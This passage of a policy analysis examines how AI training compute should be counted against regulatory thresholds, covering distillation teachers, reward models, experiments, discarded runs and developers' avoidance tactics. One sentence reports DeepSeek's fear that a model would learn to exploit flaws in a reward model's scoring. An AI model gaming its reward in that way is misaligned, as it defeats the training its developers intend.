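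These are low estimates of the compute that researchers used. Barnett counts only experiments that appear in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and later tests at a larger scale. He also excludes post-training and techniques that companies have kept secret. But researchers with less compute might still have reached the same results, so the figures are not a minimum for what the techniques required.

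Many of the useful experiments took place outside the company that benefited. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and he suspects that this overstates its contribution, since developers tend to cite their own work. Most of a developer's own experiments probably affected its model only by showing the team what not to do.

### What is not public about current models

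The figures that would settle these questions are not public for the frontier models of 2026. They include how many samples a leading developer rejects, what share of its rollouts lead to no update, how many large runs it has abandoned, and how many operations its experiments took. In 2025, Erben and colleagues could name only DeepSeek as a maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute, and they relied partly on informal conversations with employees of other companies.

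Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending commitments for compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this includes the compute for running models for customers. Denain and Wu expect that stock market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX may produce better data. But the filings would report dollars for a whole company, so a regulator would still need the developer's own records to work out how many operations went into any one model.

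## Teacher and reward models that are never deployed

Developers use some of the compute outside a model's final training run to train other complete models, solely to help train the one they will release. These include teachers for distillation and reward models for reinforcement learning. Their weights normally don't become part of the released model, but they influence what it learns.

### The three costs of distillation

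In the classic form of distillation, the teacher and the student process the same text. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In ordinary pre-training, the student learns only from the token that came next, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. In another common form of distillation, the teacher generates answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. In both forms, the finished student runs without the teacher.

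Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the compute into three parts. With the usual 2 operations per weight per token for a forward pass, their formula is:

compute ≈ (6 × student parameters × student tokens) + (2 × teacher parameters × student tokens) + (6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens)

The compute used to produce a student model consists of training the student, running the teacher on the text the student trains on, and training the teacher. If the teacher generates text instead, the compute for running it depends on how many tokens it generates.

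Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student with 100 billion parameters takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on about 13.3 trillion tokens. The compute needed to run the teacher depends on how the developer uses it.

| Use of the teacher | Training the student | Running the teacher | Total without the teacher's training | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
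| Writes 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning text | 8 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| Predicts every token the student reads | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 |

If the teacher only generates fine-tuning text, the student stays below 10^25 FLOP unless the teacher's training counts. If the teacher predicts every token the student trains on, running it takes more compute than training the student. The total then probably exceeds the threshold even under the EU guidelines, which exempt a teacher's training but not its use. Any teacher with more than three-quarters as many active parameters as this student would push the total over the threshold. A developer can store the teacher's predictions and reuse them for several students, which spreads the compute used to run the teacher among them.

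### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They varied the students' size and training data using six fixed teachers and, in separate runs, varied the teachers while keeping the students fixed. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, and they were tested on how well they predicted ordinary text. The formula the researchers fitted to the results predicts a student's error to within about 1%.

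A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own prediction error. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer match the teacher's improvement and performed worse. Using more compute to train a teacher can therefore make its student less capable.

Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. If the teacher already exists, or the developer has other uses for it, distillation produces a better student for the same compute, up to a compute limit that rises with the student's size. If the developer has to train the teacher for a single student and counts that compute, ordinary training always gives lower error. The researchers say this is to be expected, since otherwise learning through a second model would beat learning directly from the data.

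A developer with no other use for a teacher should therefore put all its compute into the model it wants to release. If it trains a teacher for one student anyway, it probably has another reason, such as a shortage of training text or a wish to keep the student's own training compute count low.

Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how best to divide compute when all three kinds are counted. For students with at least 10 billion parameters and budgets of at least 10^25 FLOP, each kind should get roughly a third. By that guide, a student that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train should have a teacher that took about the same amount. A teacher that took six times as much, as in the example, makes sense only if it has other uses.

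These recommendations extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Even training the largest model on the most data would have taken only 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The study also measures how well models predict web text, but a teacher that learned to reason through reinforcement learning may pass on skills that rarely appear there. The comparison with ordinary pre-training is therefore weak evidence about distillation in post-training.

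### One student or many

Suppose ten students, each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, learn from the 5 × 10^25 FLOP teacher. Ignoring the compute used to run the teacher, the developer has used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Adding the teacher's full training compute to each student's gives 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP per student, and these figures total more than four times what the developer used.

Dividing the teacher's compute equally among ten students avoids double counting and gives each student a total of 1.3 × 10^25. But if the developer trains 26 students, each total falls just below 10^25, although the students are no less capable. The first student's total would also depend on how many others the developer trained later.

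Dividing a teacher's compute equally among its students suits a threshold meant to track cost, because the shares add up to the compute the developer used. It doesn't suit a threshold meant to track capability, since a student's abilities don't depend on how many other students had the same teacher. If a teacher has only one student, results from Busbridge and colleagues suggest that counting the teacher's compute in full overstates the student's capability, because a model of the same size trained directly with the combined compute would do better.

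### Teachers behind released models

Meta's Llama 4 family is an example of a shared teacher. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the small and mid-sized models from a larger one, Behemoth, which Meta did not release with them. According to Epoch AI, Meta used codistillation for Maverick, the mid-sized model, meaning that teacher and student trained at the same time. A regulator that wanted to count Behemoth's training would have to decide whether to include compute used after Maverick was finished, which cannot have affected Maverick.

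The teacher can also belong to another company. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the synthetic data for phi-4, according to Epoch AI. Generating that data took a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. A teacher with ten times as many active parameters as its student would reach that ratio by writing only 7.5% as many tokens as the student read in pre-training.

A developer that pays to use another company's model often can't calculate the compute exactly, so Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the compute from what is known about the model and the market price of compute. Their exemption for open resources would cover openly available teachers, but they suggest regulators may need to count teachers that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

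According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an older small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the compute. Including BERT's training compute would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times as large.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its teacher

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how narrow accounting can leave out a teacher model. They write that DeepSeek distilled V3 partly from R1, its more powerful reasoning model, but that the widely quoted $6 million budget excludes R1's training and makes the project look far cheaper than it was. DeepSeek's papers support the claim about distillation but not the claim about the budget.

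The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's full training, or $5.576 million at $2 per hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training on longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. The total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The report doesn't list R1 among the exclusions, but 5,000 hours could hardly be enough to train a large reasoning model.

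Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that training R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours on top of its base model. V3 is built on the same base model, so most of the compute behind R1 is V3's pre-training, which the $5.576 million already includes. Adding R1's 147,000 hours raises that total by 5%, or about $294,000. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so also counting R1, the teacher, would leave V3 at about a third of the European threshold.

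V3 learned from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", which was not quite the R1 that DeepSeek released. The released R1 used some of V3's fine-tuning data, so the internal version must have come earlier. The V3 report doesn't specify what that version was based on. If DeepSeek built it on an older base model, pre-training that model would have taken additional compute.

DeepSeek also used R1's answers to help train intermediate expert models for fields such as coding and mathematics. These models then generated answers, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on the best ones. When DeepSeek tested this kind of data on an earlier model, V2.5, its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer became about twice as long.

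The published figures also cast doubt on the estimate by Epoch AI and by Erben and colleagues that R1's reasoning training took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. For R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek reports 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, generating the attempts and learning from them would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, or 2% of the pre-training compute. Processing long texts takes extra operations that the formula omits, but not enough to raise the figure tenfold.

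Counting experts could matter more for V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute is only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the European threshold. If DeepSeek trained ten experts with 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, including their total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would put V4-Pro above the threshold. That total would be 5% of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, the same share that R1's training added to V3's chip-hours.

### Reward models

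To train a reward model, a developer first collects answers and has people or another model judge them. The developer then takes an existing language model and replaces its final part with one that produces a single number, the score. Training adjusts the weights so that preferred answers score higher. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the main model's attempts. Using a reward model therefore adds to the compute needed to train the main model, mainly because the reward model must itself be trained and run.

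DeepSeek's R1 is one of the few large models for which outsiders can estimate the compute used to train and run the reward models. Guo and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 single answers, with at most 8,192 tokens per text. If every text had reached that length, training both would have taken about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. They used the reward models only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. Assuming 512 attempts per step, all at the maximum length, scoring them took at most another 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The total is about 0.03% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

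These amounts leave out the pre-training of the language model that the reward models started from. If the main model started from the same language model, the total already includes that pre-training, and adding it for each reward model would count the same operations two or three times.

Epoch AI describes reward models as computationally intensive, because developers may generate millions of answers to train them. It also notes that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those models may have taken far more compute than DeepSeek's reward models. DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and coding, and instead checked answers with fixed rules and test programs. It feared that the main model would learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, and that repeatedly retraining the reward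 model would take too much compute.

The added compute is easier to predict for a value model, which some forms of reinforcement learning use to estimate how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. The value model is usually about as large as the main model and is trained alongside it on the same attempts. Training it therefore adds about 6 operations per parameter per token to the 8 used to generate the attempts and train the main model on them. DeepSeek's group-relative method doesn't use a value model.

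Erben and colleagues would apparently count the compute used to train a value model, since they include helper models that develop together with the main model. The Commission's exemption for training auxiliary models seems to exclude this compute, even though the value model uses almost as much as the main model at this stage.

### Reused weights and imitated outputs

A developer can make a smaller version of a large model by pruning it, which means removing part of it, instead of training a new student. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by pruning a trained model and then using distillation, training what was left to imitate the original. Busbridge and colleagues list Minitron among the model families in which distillation produced better models than ordinary pre-training.

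The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce reused weights but exempt the compute used to train a teacher that the model imitates. In a Minitron-style model, the original model is both the source of the weights and the teacher, so both provisions apply to its pre-training. That pre-training presumably counts, because the released model contains weights it produced.

The difference can determine which models exceed the threshold. Suppose two developers start from a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first removes half the weights and uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train the rest to imitate the original. Running the original as the teacher adds 1.3 × 10^23, for a total of about 2.03 × 10^25. The second trains a new model of the same reduced size from random weights, using 5 × 10^24 for the student and 3.3 × 10^24 to run the teacher, for a total of 8.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

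The two small models might perform equally well, and the second developer used 25 times as much compute after the original was finished, yet only the first model is above the threshold. It is hard to justify this difference on the basis of capability. The best argument for it may be practical, since an auditor with access to the original and the first model can look for similarities in their weights, while there is no such direct comparison for a model trained to imitate a teacher.

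### What a teacher's compute is worth

Epoch AI's criticism of compute rules covers teacher models, reward models and synthetic data. Epoch AI says that teachers largely determine what a student model can learn. It adds that Kimi K2's developer used models to generate entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading rules, which current counting rules do not neatly cover. As developers rely more on such methods, Epoch AI warns, the compute that regulators count could account for a shrinking share of a model's capability.

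The criticism only partly applies to the final EU guidelines, which count the compute used to run a teacher model that generates private data. It does apply to Epoch AI's estimates, which add pre-training and post-training compute but exclude synthetic data generation. Epoch's lists of models above each threshold may therefore miss some that depend heavily on other models.

Erben and colleagues make the main objection to including teachers. They argue that even with complete records, it would be very hard to tell how much the compute used to train a helper model improved the data it produced. Converting an improvement in the main model into FLOP is a further problem. Their study was not written as a reply to Epoch AI, whose article thanks two of the study's four authors for feedback.

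This objection is strong against giving the student a share of the teacher's compute based on how much the student gained, but weaker against adding the teacher's compute in full, because existing thresholds don't convert capability into FLOP either. They count every pre-training and fine-tuning operation equally, even though some improve a model far more than others.

The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted could provide the missing conversion for one kind of distillation. It predicts a student's error with a given teacher, and a companion formula predicts the same model's error under ordinary training. A regulator could use the two to find how much ordinary training would produce an equally good model. If a student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP matched a model of the same size trained directly with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the teacher's contribution would count as 4 × 10^24 FLOP, regardless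 of how much compute the teacher itself had used.

This would put the student above the European threshold without adding the teacher's entire 5 × 10^25. But the formulas come from experiments on small models that learned to predict web text, and using them here assumes they still hold at several hundred times the compute. They also don't cover reward models or students that learn from a teacher's written answers, as V3 did.

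## The case for leaving discarded compute out

The main argument for excluding discarded compute starts from the purpose of a threshold:

1. A compute threshold stands in for what a model can do.
2. What a model can do depends on its weights.
3. Only operations that shaped the weights affect what those weights can do.
4. Therefore, only those operations should count.

On this view, a developer that trains twin models and deletes one has no reason to count the compute used to train the deleted twin, because the released model would work just as well if the other had never been trained.

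The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* (2024) advises leaving out discarded versions and branches because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". Heim and Koessler recommend the Forum's guidance on measurement, and Erben and colleagues based their own guidance on it. Casper and colleagues, who reject excluding discarded compute, point out that the Forum represents the interests of large technology companies.

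Erben and colleagues would also ignore discarded branches, but for a different reason. They think experiments are best seen as advancing the field in general, much as earlier research by other people does, rather than adding directly to one model's capabilities. This reason may not cover a search for the best settings for one particular model, since the results could be useless to anyone else. The Forum's reason, which concerns what the released model contains, still applies because none of the test models ends up in it.

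The first premise fits European law well, because the AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. California's definition of a frontier model specifies an amount of compute but no level of capability, so under California law the premise is an inference about what lawmakers wanted.

The second premise is incomplete because a model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. This weakens every threshold based on training compute, but it is no reason to count a deleted twin, which isn't used when the released model runs.

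### Selection and lessons

The third premise is the weakest because "shape" can mean two things. If it covers only operations whose results enter the arithmetic that produces the weights, the premise is false. The small test models used to choose K2-Horizon's batch size never entered that arithmetic, yet they affected every update in the large model's pre-training. If "shape" covers anything that made a difference to the weights, the premise is true but excludes much less than the Forum wants.

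Selecting the best of several trained models raises another problem for counting discarded compute. Suppose two developers each release a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The first trained only that model, while the second trained 20 and released the best. If the two released files were identical, the models could do exactly the same things, regardless of the 19 that the second developer deleted.

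But a regulator that relies on a threshold doesn't yet know what either model can do and has to predict it from compute. If the regulator knows that one model is the best of 20, it has reason to expect more of that model. Discarded runs can therefore improve the prediction even though they add nothing to the deployed model's file. The improvement is probably tiny for full-size runs of the same recipe, based on the earlier arithmetic on twin models, but it can be large for rejected samples.

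Lessons learnt by humans also contribute to a model. The European Commission accepts this in the wording of its exemption, which covers compute that "contributes to enhancing model capabilities only through lessons". The exemption therefore needs a justification other than the third premise. Erben and colleagues' point about the field justifies exempting the compute behind general discoveries such as the transformer, which any developer can use. It is a weaker justification for results that a company keeps secret, or that apply only to the model it is about to train.

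### No exchange rate into FLOP

Defenders of a narrow count can accept that experiments and auxiliary models contribute, but argue that nobody knows how to express the contribution in FLOP. Erben and colleagues make this point about auxiliary models, and it applies to experiments too. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and adding them to the total for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would raise that total by 0.0004%. A failed experiment that took 10^24 FLOP and taught the team only to avoid one setting would raise it by 10%. Counting experiments by their FLOP gives the most weight to the largest ones, which may not be the most useful.

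Compute used in ordinary training doesn't reliably predict gains in capability either. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning took little compute at the time. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2% of its original training compute. Existing laws add fine-tuning operations to the total and count each one the same as an operation in pre-training.

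The best response from defenders of a narrow count is that the size of the error depends on how much of the total is pre-training. If pre-training makes up 99%, giving the wrong weight to the other 1% hardly matters. But if experiments take several times as much compute as the final run, as they may have for Olmo 3, most of the total has no known relationship to capability. This response weakens as post-training grows, because a narrow count then also includes many operations that pre-training scaling laws don't cover.

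### How well the final run predicts capability

If the third premise is roughly true, compute used in the final run should predict a model's capabilities fairly well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute with the usual formula and compared it with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. Their estimates exclude experiments, rejected samples and the training of teacher models, so the results show how much a narrow count can explain.

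Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but it explained much more of the leading models' performance. The researchers calculated that it accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the best in the last part.

The frontier result supports a narrow count less than it seems to. Compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold in these data, and even a crude measure will track progress over such a wide range. A threshold, however, has to separate models whose compute differs by only a factor of two or three.

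At that scale, other differences are much larger. After controlling for release date and developer, the researchers found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as models at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. They estimate that 41 times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 78%. For a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 186.

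Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, fine-tuning and specialisation each explain part of this spread. If so, a narrow count misses something that makes models more capable. But adding the FLOP used for experiments would not necessarily predict capability better, since some of the most useful experiments are small. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would, and developers haven't published the figures needed to do so.

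The study also gives a reason to doubt that most lessons benefit the whole field. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score, which suggests that companies keep valuable methods to themselves. But the researchers' measure of these advantages also covers datasets and teacher models. Microsoft has the highest estimate, and its phi-4 learned from text written by GPT-4o, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may reflect compute that the formula left out.

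The data end in March 2025, and the relationship may have changed since. Erben and colleagues already thought that synthetic data, self-play and models that reason before answering had weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes a similar point about distillation. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed distillation and the reuse of existing models among the threats to compute thresholds. *Beyond Training*, from the same year, still described training compute as a useful first screen for capable models.

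Two of these developments, synthetic data and distillation, involve compute that a count limited to the final run leaves out. They are a reason to doubt such a count, but they don't support counting abandoned runs, which produce no training material for the released model.

### Calibration

Another argument for a narrow count doesn't depend on the third premise. If regulators chose a threshold based on estimates of final training runs, they should compare it only with the compute used in a model's final training run. Counting discarded compute as well, while keeping the same threshold, would make the rule stricter without anyone having decided to do so.

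In its guidelines, the European Commission supports the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP with compute calculations for eight models, most of them with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. It estimated each model's compute from parameters and training tokens, or from chip-hours and chip speed. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, for example, came to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. None of the calculations includes compute for experiments or for generating data. The Commission also uses its narrower definition of training compute at this threshold, so the compute counted for a model is the same kind used to support the threshold.

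The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may not match the Act's wide definition of the compute that counts toward it. Erben and colleagues conclude only that legislators probably chose the number to capture the most advanced models of the time. The estimates that Heim and Koessler present from that period cover training runs, not the research behind them. Although the wide definition, in recital 111, is part of the same Act as the threshold, legislators could hardly have matched the number to totals that no leading developer had published.

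Counting discarded compute could greatly increase a model's total. By the earlier estimates, the rest of Olmo 3's development took 1.7 to 5 times as many FLOP as its final pre-training, so a full count would be 2.7 to 6 times the narrow one. If other developers had similar ratios, counting everything toward a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be like lowering the threshold for final runs to between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed the 10^25 threshold if the project's other work took a little over twice that amount.

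The obvious answer is to raise the number. If full totals are typically three times as large as final runs, a regulator can count everything and set the threshold at 3 × 10^25. Microsoft, in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025), joins Erben and colleagues in recommending 10^26 on other grounds, namely that 10^25 covers too many less advanced models. (The German parliament's Lobbyregister identifies the paper as Microsoft's and dates its submission to the German economics ministry to 23 June 2025.)

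The threshold will need regular revision in any case. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period they studied, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more capable models. The compute used in final training runs has also grown four- to fivefold a year recently, a rate at which it triples in about eight to ten months. Tripling the compute counted without changing the threshold would therefore bring a typical leading developer over it less than a year earlier.

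Raising the threshold to offset a wider count corrects only for the average developer. In the audits described earlier, total use was about 1.5 times the final runs for the earlier OLMo models and 5.6 times for Olmo 3, although one figure is in electricity and the other in chip-hours. If FLOP followed the same ratios, a developer with the lower ratio would reach a threshold of 3 × 10^25 with a final run of 2 × 10^25, while one with the higher ratio would reach it with a final run of only 5.4 × 10^24. A wider count therefore changes which models are above the threshold, even after a regulator raises it. Nobody has tested whether the new ranking would reflect capability better.

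A regulator that prefers the narrow count can still consider the compute it leaves out when setting the threshold, as Heim and Koessler propose for post-training. The same approach could work for experiments. If experiments typically make models much more capable, the regulator can set a lower threshold for final runs without asking developers to add up their experimental compute.

The Commission can also classify models below the threshold, which provides a backup for models that a narrow count misses. Erben and colleagues conclude that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, and they suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A California regulator has less room to correct a narrow count, because the state's definition of a frontier model depends on the number of operations.

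### One research programme and many models

A research programme often serves several models, which raises the same problem of allocating compute as a teacher model with several students. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for experiments and then trains five models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each. If all the experimental compute counts toward every model, each has a total of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the European threshold of 10^25. If the company divides the experimental compute equally among the models, each has a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and none exceeds the threshold.

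In its 2025 reply to the Commission's consultation, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe asked whether the compute used to train Meta's Behemoth should also count toward the smaller Llama 4 models that learned from it. The Commission later exempted compute used to train teacher models, so this question no longer arises for distillation.

Double counting is sometimes justified, however. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, and the usual method counts the base's pre-training in full toward both. This is reasonable because the threshold applies to each model separately, and both contain everything the base learned. By contrast, a model may use only a few of a research programme's results, and it is hard to tell which.

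Regulators could avoid the question by changing what they regulate. Casper and colleagues suggest that duties might apply to developers or to families of related models. A company-wide total would count every operation once, but it could cover a company that trains many small models and no powerful one. The Forum would reduce the burden by requiring a developer to report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. This would help if shared research pushed a whole family of models over the threshold.

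Counting a project's compute also requires a starting date, and none of these proposals sets one. Experiments from three years ago may have influenced this year's model more than last month's experiments did. Casper and colleagues, who want to count all of a project's compute, accept that some uncertainty about basic research is unavoidable.

### Missing records

Developers can't always find out how much compute went into the data they use. In its paper on the draft guidelines, Microsoft asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute behind the portions used is technically infeasible. Synthetic text in public data is also hard to recognise. If a developer bought synthetic text from another company, the developer's chip records don't help, because that company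 generated it on its own hardware.

This is a good reason to exempt public data, as the final guidelines do, but a weaker reason to exempt private data that the developer generated itself. The first part of Microsoft's argument also no longer applies if rejected data counts, because the developer then only needs to know how much compute generated the whole private dataset, not which portions it used.

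Missing records are an even weaker reason to exclude abandoned runs. A company that rents or owns thousands of chips knows what it ran on them, and Erben and colleagues expect major developers to keep careful records of their compute. The Commission would accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as would Casper and colleagues.

Leaving out discarded compute also requires records. Erben and colleagues warn that excluding particular techniques makes estimates from chip-hours hard to use. They suggest a developer might have to run counted and uncounted work on separate machines. A full-size abandoned run is easy to separate because it has its own start and end dates, but erased steps within a successful run are harder to subtract from the total.

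### Whether developers would experiment less

If experiments count, a developer close to a threshold has a reason to run fewer of them. Suppose its planned total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a set of small tests would add 10^24. The tests might find better settings for the final run, but they would push the total over the threshold for the European systemic-risk duties. The developer might skip them and train a worse model with the same amount of compute in the final run.

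Erben and colleagues worry that thresholds could similarly discourage research into training techniques that take a lot of compute now but might prove valuable later. Their example is merging two separately trained models, which adds up their compute without a proportional increase in ability. The concern also applies to experiments, since a promising technique often fails many times before it works.

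The pressure to run fewer experiments affects only developers near the threshold, since another experiment brings no new duties to a company far above or below it. For those near it, the effect depends on how much the duties cost compared with the benefit of a better model, and no study appears to have measured it. A narrow count also encourages developers to move work into whatever category is exempt.

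### Whether safety work should be exempt

Safety work can also use compute, so a compute threshold could discourage it. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and considers using another 2 × 10^23 to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. That would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Microsoft warned that developers might avoid minor safety modifications for this reason. It was especially worried about small companies that adapt someone else's model and could cross the threshold with very little training of their own. The one-third limit for modifications in the final guidelines seems to remove most of that risk.

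The original developer has to count refusal training whether or not discarded compute is excluded, because that training updates the released weights. The choice of rule matters more for safety work that leaves nothing in the model, such as testing for dangerous abilities or training a safer version that the developer then rejects.

Casper and colleagues' exemption for work that only reduces risks to society would cover both kinds. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. They recognise that companies may present capability work as safety work, which they call "safetywashing". To claim the exemption, a developer would have to give a rigorous justification that an auditor could check.

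Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training techniques on the grounds that they are meant to improve safety. They argue that safety is often difficult to separate from capability, that safety techniques can make a model more capable, and that exemptions would make the definition less coherent. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can reduce harmful answers but also make the model more useful for other tasks, including dangerous ones.

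Both groups would count a technique that improves both safety and capabilities, since the exemption that Casper and colleagues propose already excludes work that improves capabilities. They disagree about whether anyone can reliably identify work that improves only safety. This is fairly easy for tests, which the Commission exempts as diagnostic work whatever their purpose.

The difficult cases involve training. A developer could test a model before and after refusal training and show that its general scores did not rise, although the tests might miss an improvement in some other area. The same comparison could rule out the exemption for training on human preferences. Erben and colleagues report that preference training raised Tülu 405B's average performance score from 58.2 to 61.2 and used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the original model.

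## The case for counting discarded compute

The arguments examined here for counting discarded compute concern how a developer might arrange its work to stay below a threshold, how much it can afford, and what could go wrong before it releases anything. They could hold even if a deleted twin contributed nothing to the surviving model, whereas the arguments for a narrow count mostly concern what the released model can do.

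### Moving work into exempt categories

The avoidance argument is about incentives:

1. A developer close to a threshold gains something by staying below it.
2. If a rule exempts some kinds of compute, the developer can move work into them.
3. Moving the work lowers the count without making the model correspondingly weaker.
4. Therefore, a rule should exempt as little as possible.

Casper and colleagues base their project rule on this argument. They expect developers with a reason to make a model's compute look low to find creative ways of doing so. They reject three grounds for leaving compute out of the count: that the developer could in theory have made the model without it, that it was not part of the model's own training, and that it was spent on a branch that did not lead to the final model. Their example of such a branch is close to the twin models: a developer trains several models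 with different setups and selects the one that performs best.

The rule covers preparing data, training models, testing them and building the software around them, but not human labour or the purchase of hardware. It exempts free open resources because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into a model or dataset on the web, and because anyone else could start from the same material.

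A developer could abuse this exemption by publishing a half-finished model of its own and then building on it. The suggested six-month limit on a developer's own releases is meant to prevent this, but a developer could apparently get around it by waiting a little longer. If it publishes a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^24 seven months later, its total under the proposed rule is 5 × 10^24. The total under the European Commission's existing rule is 1.3 × 10^25, because that rule counts the compute behind inherited weights whatever their age. In this case, the Commission's rule is harder to avoid than the proposal, even though the proposal is meant to close loopholes.

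Some of their other principles also address avoidance. They treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that two firms cannot avoid a threshold by splitting a project. They want separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can trade one for the other. Paying people to write training data, for example, costs much more than generating it by machine but uses much less compute. They would also require an itemised, auditable report that justifies each estimate and exemption, including the exemption for safety work.

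The European Commission already asks providers to explain how they estimated their compute, but only when they notify it that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. A developer whose exclusions bring its total down to 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission. Itemised reports would therefore do little to prevent avoidance unless developers below the threshold also had to file them.

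### The hidden teacher

The best-developed example of avoidance involves a teacher model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe a developer that trains a model above the threshold and never puts it on the market, but uses this "incognito" model to train a smaller one below the threshold, and sells that. They add that the route depends on how carefully regulators verify reported compute and whether they look for unreleased models. The Commission expressly exempted the training of teacher models in July 2025, after they wrote the paper, which made the route easier to defend in Europe.

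They propose two remedies. One would apply the extra duties to a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, much like the clause that New York later deleted. The other would make the threshold ten times lower for models trained with the help of earlier ones, which would put the European figure at 10^24 FLOP.

The factor of ten looks too high as a general rule. It rests partly on students that are about a tenth of their teacher's size, and a smaller model does not necessarily match its teacher. In the comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. For reinforcement learning agents that build on earlier agents, they cite savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. A factor of 2.5 would put the European threshold for distilled models at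 4 × 10^24, while a factor of ten would put it at 10^24, so a student trained with 2 × 10^24 would exceed the threshold only under the factor of ten.

Neither remedy adds the teacher's compute to the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos would also exclude some fine-tuning compute. For the American executive order, since revoked, they advised counting fine-tuning only if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because a smaller amount would probably not produce a detectable general improvement. This exemption could create another loophole, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.3 × 10^25 would stay below the 10^26 threshold, although the sum is 1.03 × 10^26.

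### Which compute the argument covers

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and that makes economic sense for the company. One type, "FLOP-gaming", includes building small models that perform as well as large ones, distilling a model from one above the threshold, and spreading training over many devices so that its compute is hard to measure.

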